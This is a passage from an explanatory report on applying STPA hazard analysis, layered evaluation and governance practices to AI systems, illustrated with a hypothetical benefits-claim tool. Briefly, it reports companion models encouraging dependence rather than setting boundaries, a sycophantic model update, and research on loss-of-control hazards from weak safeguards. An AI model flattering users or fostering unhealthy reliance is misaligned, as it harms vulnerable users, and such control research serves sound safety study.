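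A suitable safety constraint would require the office to decide every withheld claim within 14 days or start paying it. The office could meet this constraint by hiring inspectors or raising the cut-off. Moving old claims to the top of the list would not be enough, because the tool would still flag 20 more claims a week than the inspectors can check. After ten weeks the queue would hold 200 claims, or two weeks' work, and waits would then pass 14 days. Automatic payment after 14 days would let some faulty claims through, which is the second loss. The city therefore still has to decide how much of one loss it will accept to avoid the other.

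Once the office knows about the hazard, it can easily measure it by counting claims that have waited more than 14 days. An experienced manager might have thought of the hazard without STPA, but the method makes someone ask about lateness before the tool goes live. The office still needs the fairness metrics for the third loss, since a tool with no backlog could flag far more women than men.

### What the method has found in AI systems

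*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) proposed using safety engineering for responsible AI, and *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) compared STPA with FMEA on text-to-image software. The most detailed application is in *From Silos to Systems* (2024), where Rismani, Dobbe and Moon analysed three AI systems with help from people who built or used such technology.

| System | How they gathered information | Examples of what they found |
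|---|---|---|
| Software that warns of sepsis in premature babies | A meeting with the developers and a published paper | A doctor may misread or overtrust an alert and make the wrong diagnosis |
| Software that sets insulin doses in an artificial pancreas | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months | The pump may fail to release the required amount in time |
| Text-to-image tools for planning videos | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people | A reviewer may lack time to check a dataset before launch, which can lead to a poor safety filter |

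In the sepsis case, an audit of the model alone could find its accuracy and fairness acceptable but miss the danger that arises when a doctor trusts an imperfect alert too much. The control structure also depended on hospital policy. An alert that doctors may ignore is feedback that informs their decision, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the same model in effect controls the doctor.

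Rismani, Dobbe and Moon also had to adapt STPA, which engineers usually apply to machines whose abilities stay fixed. With AI, developers may retrain the model or people may find new uses for it, and the existing safeguards may then no longer be enough. The researchers therefore added such changes to the causes that analysts should look for. They also widened the losses to include privacy, creativity and diversity. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA to check whether AI meets ethical requirements, similarly includes loss of fairness.

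More recent work applies STPA to the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that several AI systems could each behave exactly as trained and still create a hazard together. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyzes a hazard in which a company's safeguards are too weak for the model it has deployed. The resulting constraints require the company to detect this mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model can do. The company can meet these constraints only if it knows what its model can do, so the system-level analysis creates a need for good tests of the model.

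Software that learns by trial and error raises another difficulty, because no engineer wrote down its rules for choosing an action. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets STPA's steps for such software. It also describes STPA as a worst-case method, which is a strength when a single accident could kill someone. But STPA does not estimate how likely each scenario is, so an office with 40 scenarios and enough money to deal with five would need some other way to choose among them.

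STPA also takes time. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used STPA, FMEA or fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of failures. STPA was the most effective at identifying software safety requirements but took the longest. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand. They were beginners, so the experiment is weak evidence about how long professionals would need.

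Language models could do some of the repetitive work, as *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool of this kind and lists several hazards the tool creates, including unlogged requests to the model and reports emailed with errors still in them. These hazards arise in the software around the language model, so replacing the model would not remove them.

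None of this yet shows that STPA makes AI safer. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon checked the hazards they identified against published research and with experts, but did not test whether acting on the results prevented harm.

### Evaluation at three layers

A hazard analysis identifies what could go wrong, and an organisation then needs evidence on whether it is happening. The three layers of evaluation that Weidinger and colleagues propose show where to look for that evidence:

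| Layer | What evaluators study | Question about the benefits tool |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Outputs, training data and technical parts such as filters | How often does it flag a sound claim? |
| Human interaction | People who use the system or encounter its outputs | Do inspectors look less carefully at claims with low scores? |
| Systemic impact | Effects on society, the economy, the environment or a smaller system such as a hospital | Do more tenants fall behind on rent? |

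Evaluators can study some effects on people in a single session, while others appear only after long use. The middle layer also covers harm to the workers who label data. Results at one layer can help evaluators anticipate problems at another. For example, if software works worse for one group of users, that group may later gain less from it economically.

Weidinger and colleagues collected every safety evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023 and that had already been applied to generative AI. Most were at the capability layer, and few were at the other two layers. Three-quarters tested only text. Four evaluations tested audio, and none tested video. Coverage was also narrow within popular subjects. Of the 83 evaluations of how AI represents different groups, 17% tested for bias linking gender to occupation, while few covered discrimination by age, religion or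 disability.

Their list included only what the group knew about, and generative AI was still new to most of the public. Later surveys use different categories, so they cannot show exactly how the balance has changed. About a quarter of the measures Rismani and colleagues counted examine how the user interacts with an output, but many of those concern older kinds of AI.

Stanford HAI reviewed the test results that developers reported for seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Almost all the developers published results on standard tests of general ability. Most results were missing for nine tests of safety and responsibility, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two. Companies also run internal tests, so the missing results do not prove that they neglected safety. But publishing results for all nine tests would add little information about the other two layers,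 because the nine tests involve no human users.

Research on AI companions shows what the second layer can add. A benchmark called INTIMA tests models with 368 prompts like those lonely users might write. The tested models encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries. Another study examined more than 35,000 excerpts from conversations with Replika, a companion app, and found harms that included harassment, verbal abuse and self-harm. The benchmark can compare models under identical conditions, while the excerpts show what happened to real users. However, the excerpts came from an online community, where people may be more likely to share unusual conversations, so the study cannot show how common these harms are.

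### What incident databases can tell us

Evaluators can also learn from past harm. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Stanford HAI reports that the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor counts far more. Its monthly total peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326.

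The OECD monitor finds nearly as many incidents in an average month as the AI Incident Database records in a year, largely because they collect cases differently. Human editors review each submission to the AI Incident Database, which makes its records more reliable but slower to appear. It covers English-language media and prominent cases best. The OECD uses software to search news in many languages.

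These records are useful for hazard analysis because they contain events a team might not have imagined. In one 2025 case, criminals used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans that they were in a private relationship with him, and one woman nearly divorced her husband. A company that makes video software could add this kind of loss to its list before releasing a product.

The databases cannot show whether AI is becoming more dangerous per use. Reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 55% in 2025. If use of AI rose by 80% over the same period, reports per use would have fallen by about 14%. Journalists may also have become more interested in AI, which would raise the count even if nothing else had changed.

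Many harms also never become news. A fake video of a famous actor attracts reporters, but a benefits claimant who has waited ten weeks may not know that a tool put her and 119 other people at the bottom of a list. The office could find them all in its own records in a few minutes, so an internal count is much better than a public database for this kind of harm.

### Where the system ends

One objection is that analysts can get almost any result by choosing what to include. STPA guidance from Eclipse, an open-source software foundation, calls the system boundary "an arbitrary construct" that analysts define for their own purposes. The firm that sells the benefits tool could draw the boundary around its software, leave out the number of inspectors, and treat the backlog as someone else's responsibility. A wide boundary has drawbacks too. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities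 for an effective science* reviews methods for studying safety in organisations and finds that the challenges increase as the system under study grows.

Kroll and colleagues suggest that analysts include as much of the system's development, operation and management as they need to assess how the losses they have defined could occur. If one loss is that eligible people go without money, the analysts have to include the inspectors, because a shortage of inspectors leads to that loss, but they can leave out the city's parks department. The boundary then depends mostly on the choice of losses, which outsiders can see and dispute.

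Rismani, Dobbe and Moon add that the boundary should contain things the designers can partly control. They compare this with repairing a roof, where the builders can put a fence around their own roof but not the neighbour's. For text-to-image software, they found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary, so they studied the making and sharing of one storyboard. At that scale, they could identify people who choose the prompts, set the filters and decide whether to publish.

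This limit could let a firm exclude whatever it prefers not to control. The seller of the benefits tool does not employ the inspectors, but it could refuse to supply an office that cannot check every claim the tool flags. Recording the hazards that cross the boundary and naming the organisation that can deal with each would be safer. A test of the model also has a boundary, drawn around the model, which people seldom have to defend.

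STPA may also leave things out because it describes every relationship as control and feedback. For example, some people might stop claiming benefits after hearing that the office withheld a friend's money. Nobody ordered them to stop, and their absence produces no feedback, so they are easy to miss in the diagram.

### Whether analysts agree

Two teams that carry out STPA on the same system may draw different diagrams and find different hazards, whereas two auditors who calculate the same fairness metric from the same file will get the same number. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) checked whether analysts using STPA and two similar methods got consistent results when they repeated an analysis, and whether their results matched a reference analysis. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods scored only weak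 to moderate on both tests.

STPA did better when McCormack, Read and Hulme compared four methods in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*. STPA found the largest share of the risks in a benchmark analysis and had the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But a different analyst applied each method, so the person who used STPA may have been better at finding risks. The comparison also concerned physical work, and the benchmark was an expert's judgement about a hypothetical workplace.

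Several analysts can work separately and combine their lists of hazards. If each finds 60% of the hazards and their oversights are independent, three analysts will find about 94%. If they all overlook the same hazards, three will do no better than one, which is a good reason to include a benefits claimant as well as engineers. *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* (Dallat, Salmon and Goode) found that a related method achieved high validity when participants' analyses were pooled. Pooling also combines everyone's false alarms, which someone has to sort through.

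More detailed instructions may help too. For software that adjusts itself while running, *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) provides a reference diagram and a minimum set of unsafe actions and causes to consider. The paper reports that following the steps for building the diagram often meant going back to check details, but it does not test whether different analysts using these instructions would agree.

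The objection is a good reason not to treat an STPA report as proof that a system is safe, but a weaker reason to avoid the method, because a hazard that only one of three teams finds may still be real. In the benefits office, anyone can check the claim about the backlog by looking at the oldest files.

### Tracing wide effects to one tool

The wider an effect is, the more causes it is likely to have besides the AI system. If rent arrears rise in the year after the benefits office introduces its tool, the tool may be responsible, but rents may also have gone up or a large employer may have closed. Weidinger and colleagues accept that systemic impacts are often hard to assess because societies and economies are complex and noisy. Some effects also appear only after many people have started using a system, which is too late to prevent the first harm.

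The office can avoid part of this problem by measuring a more direct effect of the tool. It may never know how much the tool contributed to arrears across the city, but it can count how many eligible people the tool left without money and for how long. It could then ask those people whether they missed a rent payment. Their answers would connect this measurement to a harm, at least for that group.

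To measure wider effects, the city needs a comparison. Suppose it introduces the tool at half its offices, chosen at random. Over the next year, the share of claimants in arrears rises from 5% to 8% at those offices and from 5% to 7% at the others. Rising rents should affect both halves about equally, so the best estimate is that the tool added one percentage point. With only a few offices, that difference could be due to chance. The Swedish breast-screening trial randomly assigned individual women rather than offices, which gave it much larger groups to compare.

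Such a comparison is impossible for an effect that reaches everyone at once, such as a loss of public trust in photographs. Evaluators then have to rely on forecasts or on experience with similar technologies, and their estimates will be much less certain. A city can usually make the comparison by introducing a benefits tool at a few offices first, but it can no longer do so once every office is using the tool.

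## Design and governance practices, and the evidence that they work

Once the benefits office knows that its tool leaves some eligible people without money for weeks, someone still has to raise the cut-off, hire inspectors or start paying people while they wait. Organisations use many practices to turn such findings into decisions, from ethics committees to software that can switch a model off, but researchers know little about whether these practices reduce harm. *Responsible AI Governance* (Batool, Zowghi and Bano, 2024) reviewed 61 academic papers on governing AI and classed only 19 as empirical. Only five of the 61 covered all four questions of who should govern, what they should govern, at which stage and by what means, and one of those five did not name the responsible parties.

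### The Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue

In software engineering, a pattern is a reusable solution to a common problem. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, by Lu and colleagues, draws its patterns from the 274 academic, industry and government items mentioned earlier. Each entry describes a problem, a solution, its benefits and drawbacks, and its "known uses" (organisations or products that already apply it). Known uses show that a pattern can be put into practice, but not that it reduces harm.

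Lu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services*, count 63 patterns of three kinds:

| Kind | Patterns | Who applies them | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 24 | Regulators, managers and project teams | Certification, ethics committees, ethics training |
| Process | 17 | Development teams | Checkable ethical requirements, simulation before launch, release in phases |
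| Product | 22 | Designers of the software | An off switch, a log of decisions, continuous monitoring |

Ethical risk assessment is a governance pattern in which an organisation extends its usual IT risk assessment, or designs a new one, to cover ethical problems. The Australian state of New South Wales requires its agencies to do this when they develop AI. Lu and colleagues believe such assessments could prevent most incidents, though they give no figures. They also list as drawbacks that the results depend on subjective judgement and that organisations often assess a system only once. The benefits office, for example, could have assessed its tool carefully while it still paid people during checks, and found no danger of long waits.

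Phased release is part of a process pattern called continuous deployment. The team gives a new version to a small group of users first, keeps the old version running beside it, and switches back if something goes wrong. This is complex and expensive to run, and it can miss rare faults. For example, a fault that affects one loan applicant in 200 has a 61% chance of affecting nobody in a first group of 100.

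The AI mode switcher is a product pattern that lets a user or operator turn the AI component on and off. It can include a way to overrule the AI's decisions, a fallback that returns the system to its earlier state, and a guard that keeps the AI off outside approved conditions. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) lists reduced efficiency among the drawbacks. If the benefits office switched off its tool, staff would have to sort 2,000 claims a week by hand.

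### A chatbot for a bank's customers

To try out the catalogue, Lu and colleagues went through the stages of building a financial chatbot with IBM's Watson Assistant software. One of them worked at the Australian bank Westpac. They looked for risks at each stage and matched them with patterns:

| Stage | Example of a risk | Example of a suggested practice |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The chatbot's name or tone offends a group of people | Collect ethical requirements from the people concerned |
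| Conversation design | The experts who write the answers have similar backgrounds | Build a more diverse team |
| Implementation | The software suggests a bad setting | Have a developer approve each suggestion |
| Testing | The test cases contain private data | Assess the test cases as well as the chatbot |
| Deployment | A fault reaches many customers at once | Release the chatbot in phases |
| Monitoring | The chatbot gives unethical answers | Record conversations and have experts or auditors review them |

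One requirement starts with an Indigenous customer who wants answers in English and an Indigenous language. The team rewrites this as a testable rule that every response must come with several language options, including an Indigenous one. The rule is much clearer than "respect human values", but it doesn't specify which of Australia's many Indigenous languages to offer, and a chatbot with a poor translation would pass.

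The team would ideally train the chatbot on questions from call-centre records, but these are hard to get, so experienced staff write down what they think customers would ask. This calls for caution, because the simulated patients in the medical chatbot trial described earlier did not behave like real ones. Similarly, a customer confused about a fee may not phrase the question as a bank employee would.

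Lu and colleagues conclude that the catalogue is useful, and they identified two more patterns during the exercise. However, the people who judged the catalogue had also helped build it. They did not compare wrong answers or complaints with and without the patterns, so the case shows how to apply the catalogue but not whether it reduces harm.

### An assurance case for fairness

A team that has adopted many patterns may still be unable to explain why the resulting system is acceptable. An assurance case gives that explanation as a structured argument. It breaks a main claim down into more specific claims and supports each of these with evidence that others can inspect and challenge.

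Kaas and colleagues illustrate the method with a tool that helps clinicians judge whether a patient with type 2 diabetes is likely to develop high blood pressure. Its developers selected 42,000 of 476,000 patient records and used the 20 most frequently recorded facts. A short case for the claim that this tool is fair might look like this:

| Life-cycle phase | Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible challenge |
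|---|---|---|---|
| Project design | Patients and clinicians helped to define the problem | Minutes of meetings | Did their comments change anything? |
| Project design | The selected records represent the clinic's patients | A comparison with the other 434,000 records | Who rarely visits a clinic and has no record at all? |
| Model development | The tool misses similar shares of high-risk patients in each group | Test results by sex and ethnicity | Why does the team compare this error and not false alarms? |
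| Deployment | Clinicians can recognise and overrule a bad prediction | A trial with clinicians, then records of their decisions | Do they overrule wrong predictions more often than right ones? |

A fairness metric is evidence for only one row. The argument can also cover the clinicians, who might lose skill or their patients' trust by relying on the tool too much.

The structure makes gaps easier to see, but it can also make weak evidence look orderly. If the main claim depends on all four supporting claims, and each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 66%. Kroll and colleagues therefore want someone assigned to question the case, and mention a study in which a sociologist was particularly valuable in that role.

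Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft, but one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the case already assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the design flaws behind the fire. One failure doesn't show that assurance cases are useless, since the accidents they prevent are never investigated. The diabetes example demonstrates the method, but no published trial seems to have tested whether an assurance case makes an AI system fairer.

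### Traceability, datasheets and model cards

Much of the evidence for an assurance case should come from records made during development. Traceability is the ability to follow a system's behaviour back to the requirements and decisions that produced it. Transparency is a weaker property, because an organisation can disclose a great deal without helping anyone find the cause of a failure. Kroll and colleagues explain that traceability gives records a purpose by linking them to reviews at particular stages and when work passes between teams.

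The benefits office would be transparent if it published the tool's cut-off of 70. To make that number traceable, it would have to record who chose it, when, and on what assumptions. One assumption was that the office would keep paying people during a check. If the office had been required to review every decision that relied on this assumption before changing its payment policy, someone would probably have noticed the danger.

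Two of the patterns help keep such records. A co-versioning registry links each version of a model to its data, code and settings, and an ethical black box records what the system does for later investigation. Lu and colleagues list privacy as the black box's drawback. In a benefits office, for example, the log would contain every claimant's finances.

Datasheets and model cards have become common in AI work. A datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, describes a dataset's purpose and contents, how its creators collected and cleaned the data, and which uses are unsuitable. A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describes a trained model, including its intended uses, test results for different groups and known limits. A lender could learn from a datasheet that the repayment records come from a single region, and from a model card that nobody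 tested the model on self-employed people.

These documents help only if the lender reads them and can still choose another model. Kroll and colleagues find many competing formats but little research on whether they make systems safer by improving the accuracy or communication of information about risk. Documentation can make matters worse when it is so long that a reviewer with an hour to read it may miss an important warning on page 90.

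### Monitoring and the authority to stop a release

Monitoring can show what has changed since a system's documents were written. A pattern called the continuous ethical validator checks a running system's results against its ethical requirements and sends an alert when, for example, approval rates for two groups diverge. Several companies sell software of this kind. Lu and colleagues note that the pattern may not suit every ethical risk. Alerts also help only if someone can act on them. The benefits office could measure its backlog perfectly and still leave people waiting if the employee who received the alerts could not suspend checks or start payments.

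Large internet companies have dealt with a similar problem through site reliability engineering (SRE), a discipline developed at Google. Its main tool is the error budget, the amount of failure managers agree to tolerate over a period. If a service has to work 99.9% of the time, it may be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. A faulty update that causes a 30-minute outage leaves about 13 minutes. Once the team has used up the budget, it stops launching new features and works on reliability.

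This arrangement is useful because managers accept the rule before they know whose launch it will delay. An engineer who wants to stop a release then doesn't have to argue the case from scratch. OpenAI had no such rule for behavioural problems before its sycophantic update of April 2025.

The standard SRE textbook says that the error budget removes the politics from these negotiations. Kroll and colleagues argue that it instead moves the politics earlier and makes them formal. Senior managers can often still overrule a halt, but SRE deliberately discourages this by requiring a written analysis afterwards.

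An error budget needs changes before it can protect people from an AI system. Site reliability engineering (SRE) treats some failures as an acceptable trade-off for new features. If the benefits office allowed ten late payments a month, it would be accepting harm to ten claimants. It could instead count near misses, such as claims still waiting after ten days. After the twentieth near miss in a month, the office would stop withholding new payments until it had cleared the queue.

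The good record of large platforms is encouraging evidence for site reliability engineering (SRE), but these companies also have money and skilled staff, so their record doesn't show how much error budgets contributed. Kroll and colleagues cite no study of whether error budgets reduce unfair or otherwise harmful AI decisions.

### What NIST and ISO ask of organisations

An organisation that wants one framework for all these activities can use the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It groups the work into four functions: "govern" covers policies, roles and culture; "map" covers the context and the people a system may affect; "measure" covers assessing risks; and "manage" covers deciding what to do about them. For the benefits tool, the office would have to identify claimants who depend on the money,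 measure their waits, and make someone responsible for acting on the results.

NIST leaves the details to each organisation, so its framework is flexible, but an organisation can't easily fall short of it. For example, the framework has no rule that 14 days is too long to wait. Kroll and colleagues observe that applying it takes a lot of interpretation, and that few if any approaches to risk management in computing have proved able to identify problems across a whole system.

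ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies and procedures for managing AI. The organisation must set an AI policy and objectives, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, carry out internal audits, have top management review the results, and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor can then certify that the system meets the standard.

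A certificate shows that the auditor found these procedures in place. An organisation with good procedures can still choose a poor fairness metric, so certification does not establish that a particular model is fair. According to Kroll and colleagues, how to ensure that such a management system works in practice remains an open research question. A useful study would compare similar organisations before and after certification, measuring complaints or wrongful refusals rather than the number of written policies.

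### Building the controls into the software

The engineer Otman Basir wants the software itself to enforce more of these commitments. Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, proposes six layers:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1. Value grounding | Turns values such as fairness into measures and limits |
| 2. Impact modelling | Looks for effects on people and institutions, including feedback loops |
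| 3. Design-time safeguards | Builds the limits into the model, data and workflow |
| 4. Behavioural feedback | Checks whether users rely on the system too much |
| 5. Continuous auditing | Compares the running system with its limits and triggers a response |
| 6. Governance | Sets the limits, hears appeals and authorises major changes |

In a hospital, for instance, layer 1 might limit how much the software's rate of missed urgent cases can differ between groups. If the difference exceeded that limit, layer 5 could alert staff, require more human review or propose returning to an earlier version. Layer 6 would decide on larger changes. Like a thermostat, the system responds when a measurement leaves a set range.

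Choosing what to measure is harder than it is for a thermostat. Basir's measure of autonomy is:

A = 1 − (decisions made by automation alone)/(all decisions)

In his illustrative scorecard, A must be at least 0.80. Suppose the benefits office sends 120 of its 2,000 weekly claims to inspectors and pays the other 1,880 automatically. If these payments count as decisions made by automation alone, A is 0.06. To reach 0.80, people would have to review 1,600 claims a week, but the inspectors can check only 100. The delays would hurt the claimants the limit is meant to protect. A sensible governance board would calculate A only for decisions that withhold money, but protecting claimants would then depend as much on the board's judgement as on the software.

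Basir's measure of fairness drift compares the model's current predictions for each group with its earlier ones, so it cannot detect unfairness that was present at launch and has not changed. The separate limit on differences in error rates could detect this unfairness if the organisation knows which decisions were wrong.

Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, goes further and defines a system as responsible only if it cannot enter certain forbidden states. He represents the system as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. In the benefits office, each token could be a claim, and a wait of more than 14 days could be forbidden. The software could be set to withhold no more payments while 200 claims were waiting. If inspectors checked 100 claims a week, oldest first, no claim would wait more than 14 days, whatever scores the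 tool produced.

This is a much stronger control than an alert, but it depends on the inspectors being present. Basir correctly argues that if a system can reach a forbidden state, correcting it afterwards cannot guarantee that it will never enter that state. He also claims that a system that keeps running will eventually enter it, which doesn't follow. If the chance of entering the state were 25% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total chance could never exceed 50%.

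The examples in both papers are illustrative, and Basir left building and evaluating the full design to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the design reduces harm.

### Whether participation gives people influence

People affected by a system could help choose its limits and forbidden states. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) examines whether companies involve them. The researchers first reviewed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector and found five reasons for participation: to share power over decisions, understand the setting, anticipate risks, build understanding and trust, and let the public scrutinise the system.

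They then surveyed 130 people who worked on AI and interviewed ten of them. To avoid hearing only about good intentions, they asked most survey questions about one particular system the person had worked on. Companies involved other people mainly for commercial reasons, such as improving the product for customers or complying with rules. Kroll and colleagues summarise the study as showing that participation usually starts late and rarely includes people who are affected by a system but do not use it.

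Kallina and colleagues trace part of this to ordinary software methods, which already rely on feedback from customers and users. In the loan example, the software firm's customer is the lender and its users are the loan officers, so the firm could meet both every month and never speak to an applicant. An applicant might ask for a simple way to correct her records, while the lender might prefer fewer appeals.

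The survey is limited because 99 of its respondents came from a commercial pool of research participants and the interviewees volunteered. It covered practices but not harm to users. Still, its results are consistent with an earlier review of 80 academic projects, most of which consulted people without letting them influence the main objectives.

Wikipedia's ORES project is a more hopeful case. It built models that help volunteers judge the quality of edits, and let community members test early versions, adjust settings and relabel the training data. According to Kroll and colleagues, this resolved many biases and errors. The volunteers could change the models, whereas Amsterdam's welfare recipients could comment on Smart Check but not stop it. However, ORES is a single project with no controlled comparison, and Wikipedia's volunteers already had unusual influence over the site.

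### When compliance is only symbolic

All these practices leave visible signs of care, such as minutes, certificates and charts, which an organisation can produce without letting them affect its decisions. Researchers call this symbolic compliance. The accounting scholar Michael Power described some audits as "expensive but meaningless rituals". Kroll and colleagues give the example of organisations that respond to a duty to prevent sexual harassment with the minimum paperwork the rules require. Staff may do this for innocent reasons, such as having no time to work out which of several conflicting rules matters.

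A governance practice carried out only as a formality can be worse than none if it reassures people who would otherwise have kept looking for problems. For example, managers who see a completed risk assessment may stop asking about risks. But a practice that fails to change one decision may still help prevent later bad ones, because a documented warning that was ignored can help a whistleblower, a journalist or a court.

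The same kind of practice can have very different effects in different places, as studies of surgical safety checklists show. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after operations fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals introduced a checklist. In 2014 Urbach and colleagues reported that when 101 hospitals in the Canadian province of Ontario adopted such checklists, the rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some Ontario teams may have filled in the checklist without changing how they worked, though these hospitals also had less room to improve. AI developers have no comparable evidence for model cards or ethics committees.

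A common response is that organisations need a safety culture as well as procedures. Kroll and colleagues agree that culture matters but warn against treating it as another component, citing the sociologist Susan Silbey's criticism of engineers who treat culture like an operating system that someone can install. A culture grows out of a group's history and its differences in power, so employees who are told they may question a launch will also remember what happened to the last person who did.

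Kroll and colleagues cite research in which team training substantially improved safety by helping people overcome rank and rigid roles. After such training, a junior pilot may overrule a senior one in an emergency. The effect lasts only if the airline accepts the consequences when the junior pilot turns out to be wrong.

### When a practice changes a decision

A practice is most likely to matter when the organisation has decided in advance how it will respond to a bad result. For example, the benefits office could commit to stop withholding payments if 20 claims wait more than ten days, rather than promising only to monitor waiting times. The check also has to come early enough, because changes are harder to make the day before a launch, when the product is finished and the contract is signed.

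Whoever does the check needs access to the relevant facts, protection from retaliation and enough authority to affect the outcome. An official critic without these may only make the process look careful. Someone senior can keep the power to overrule a halt, but should have to give signed, written reasons, because exceptions that nobody has to justify soon become normal.

Firms with little reason to meet these conditions need outside pressure. Kroll and colleagues say this pressure includes consequences for ignoring documented hazards and protection for people who report them. Aviation has reporting schemes that provide such protection. Legal duties can also help if regulators check what happened as well as the firm's records.

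An organisation can also test its own practices. In chaos engineering, software teams deliberately cause failures to see whether a running service recovers. A company could test its governance the same way by planting one known fault, such as a group missing from the training data, in each of 20 versions of a system that will never reach the public. If reviewers find 18 of the faults but managers still approve 12 of those 18 versions, the main problem is the managers' decisions, and giving reviewers better tests will not solve it.
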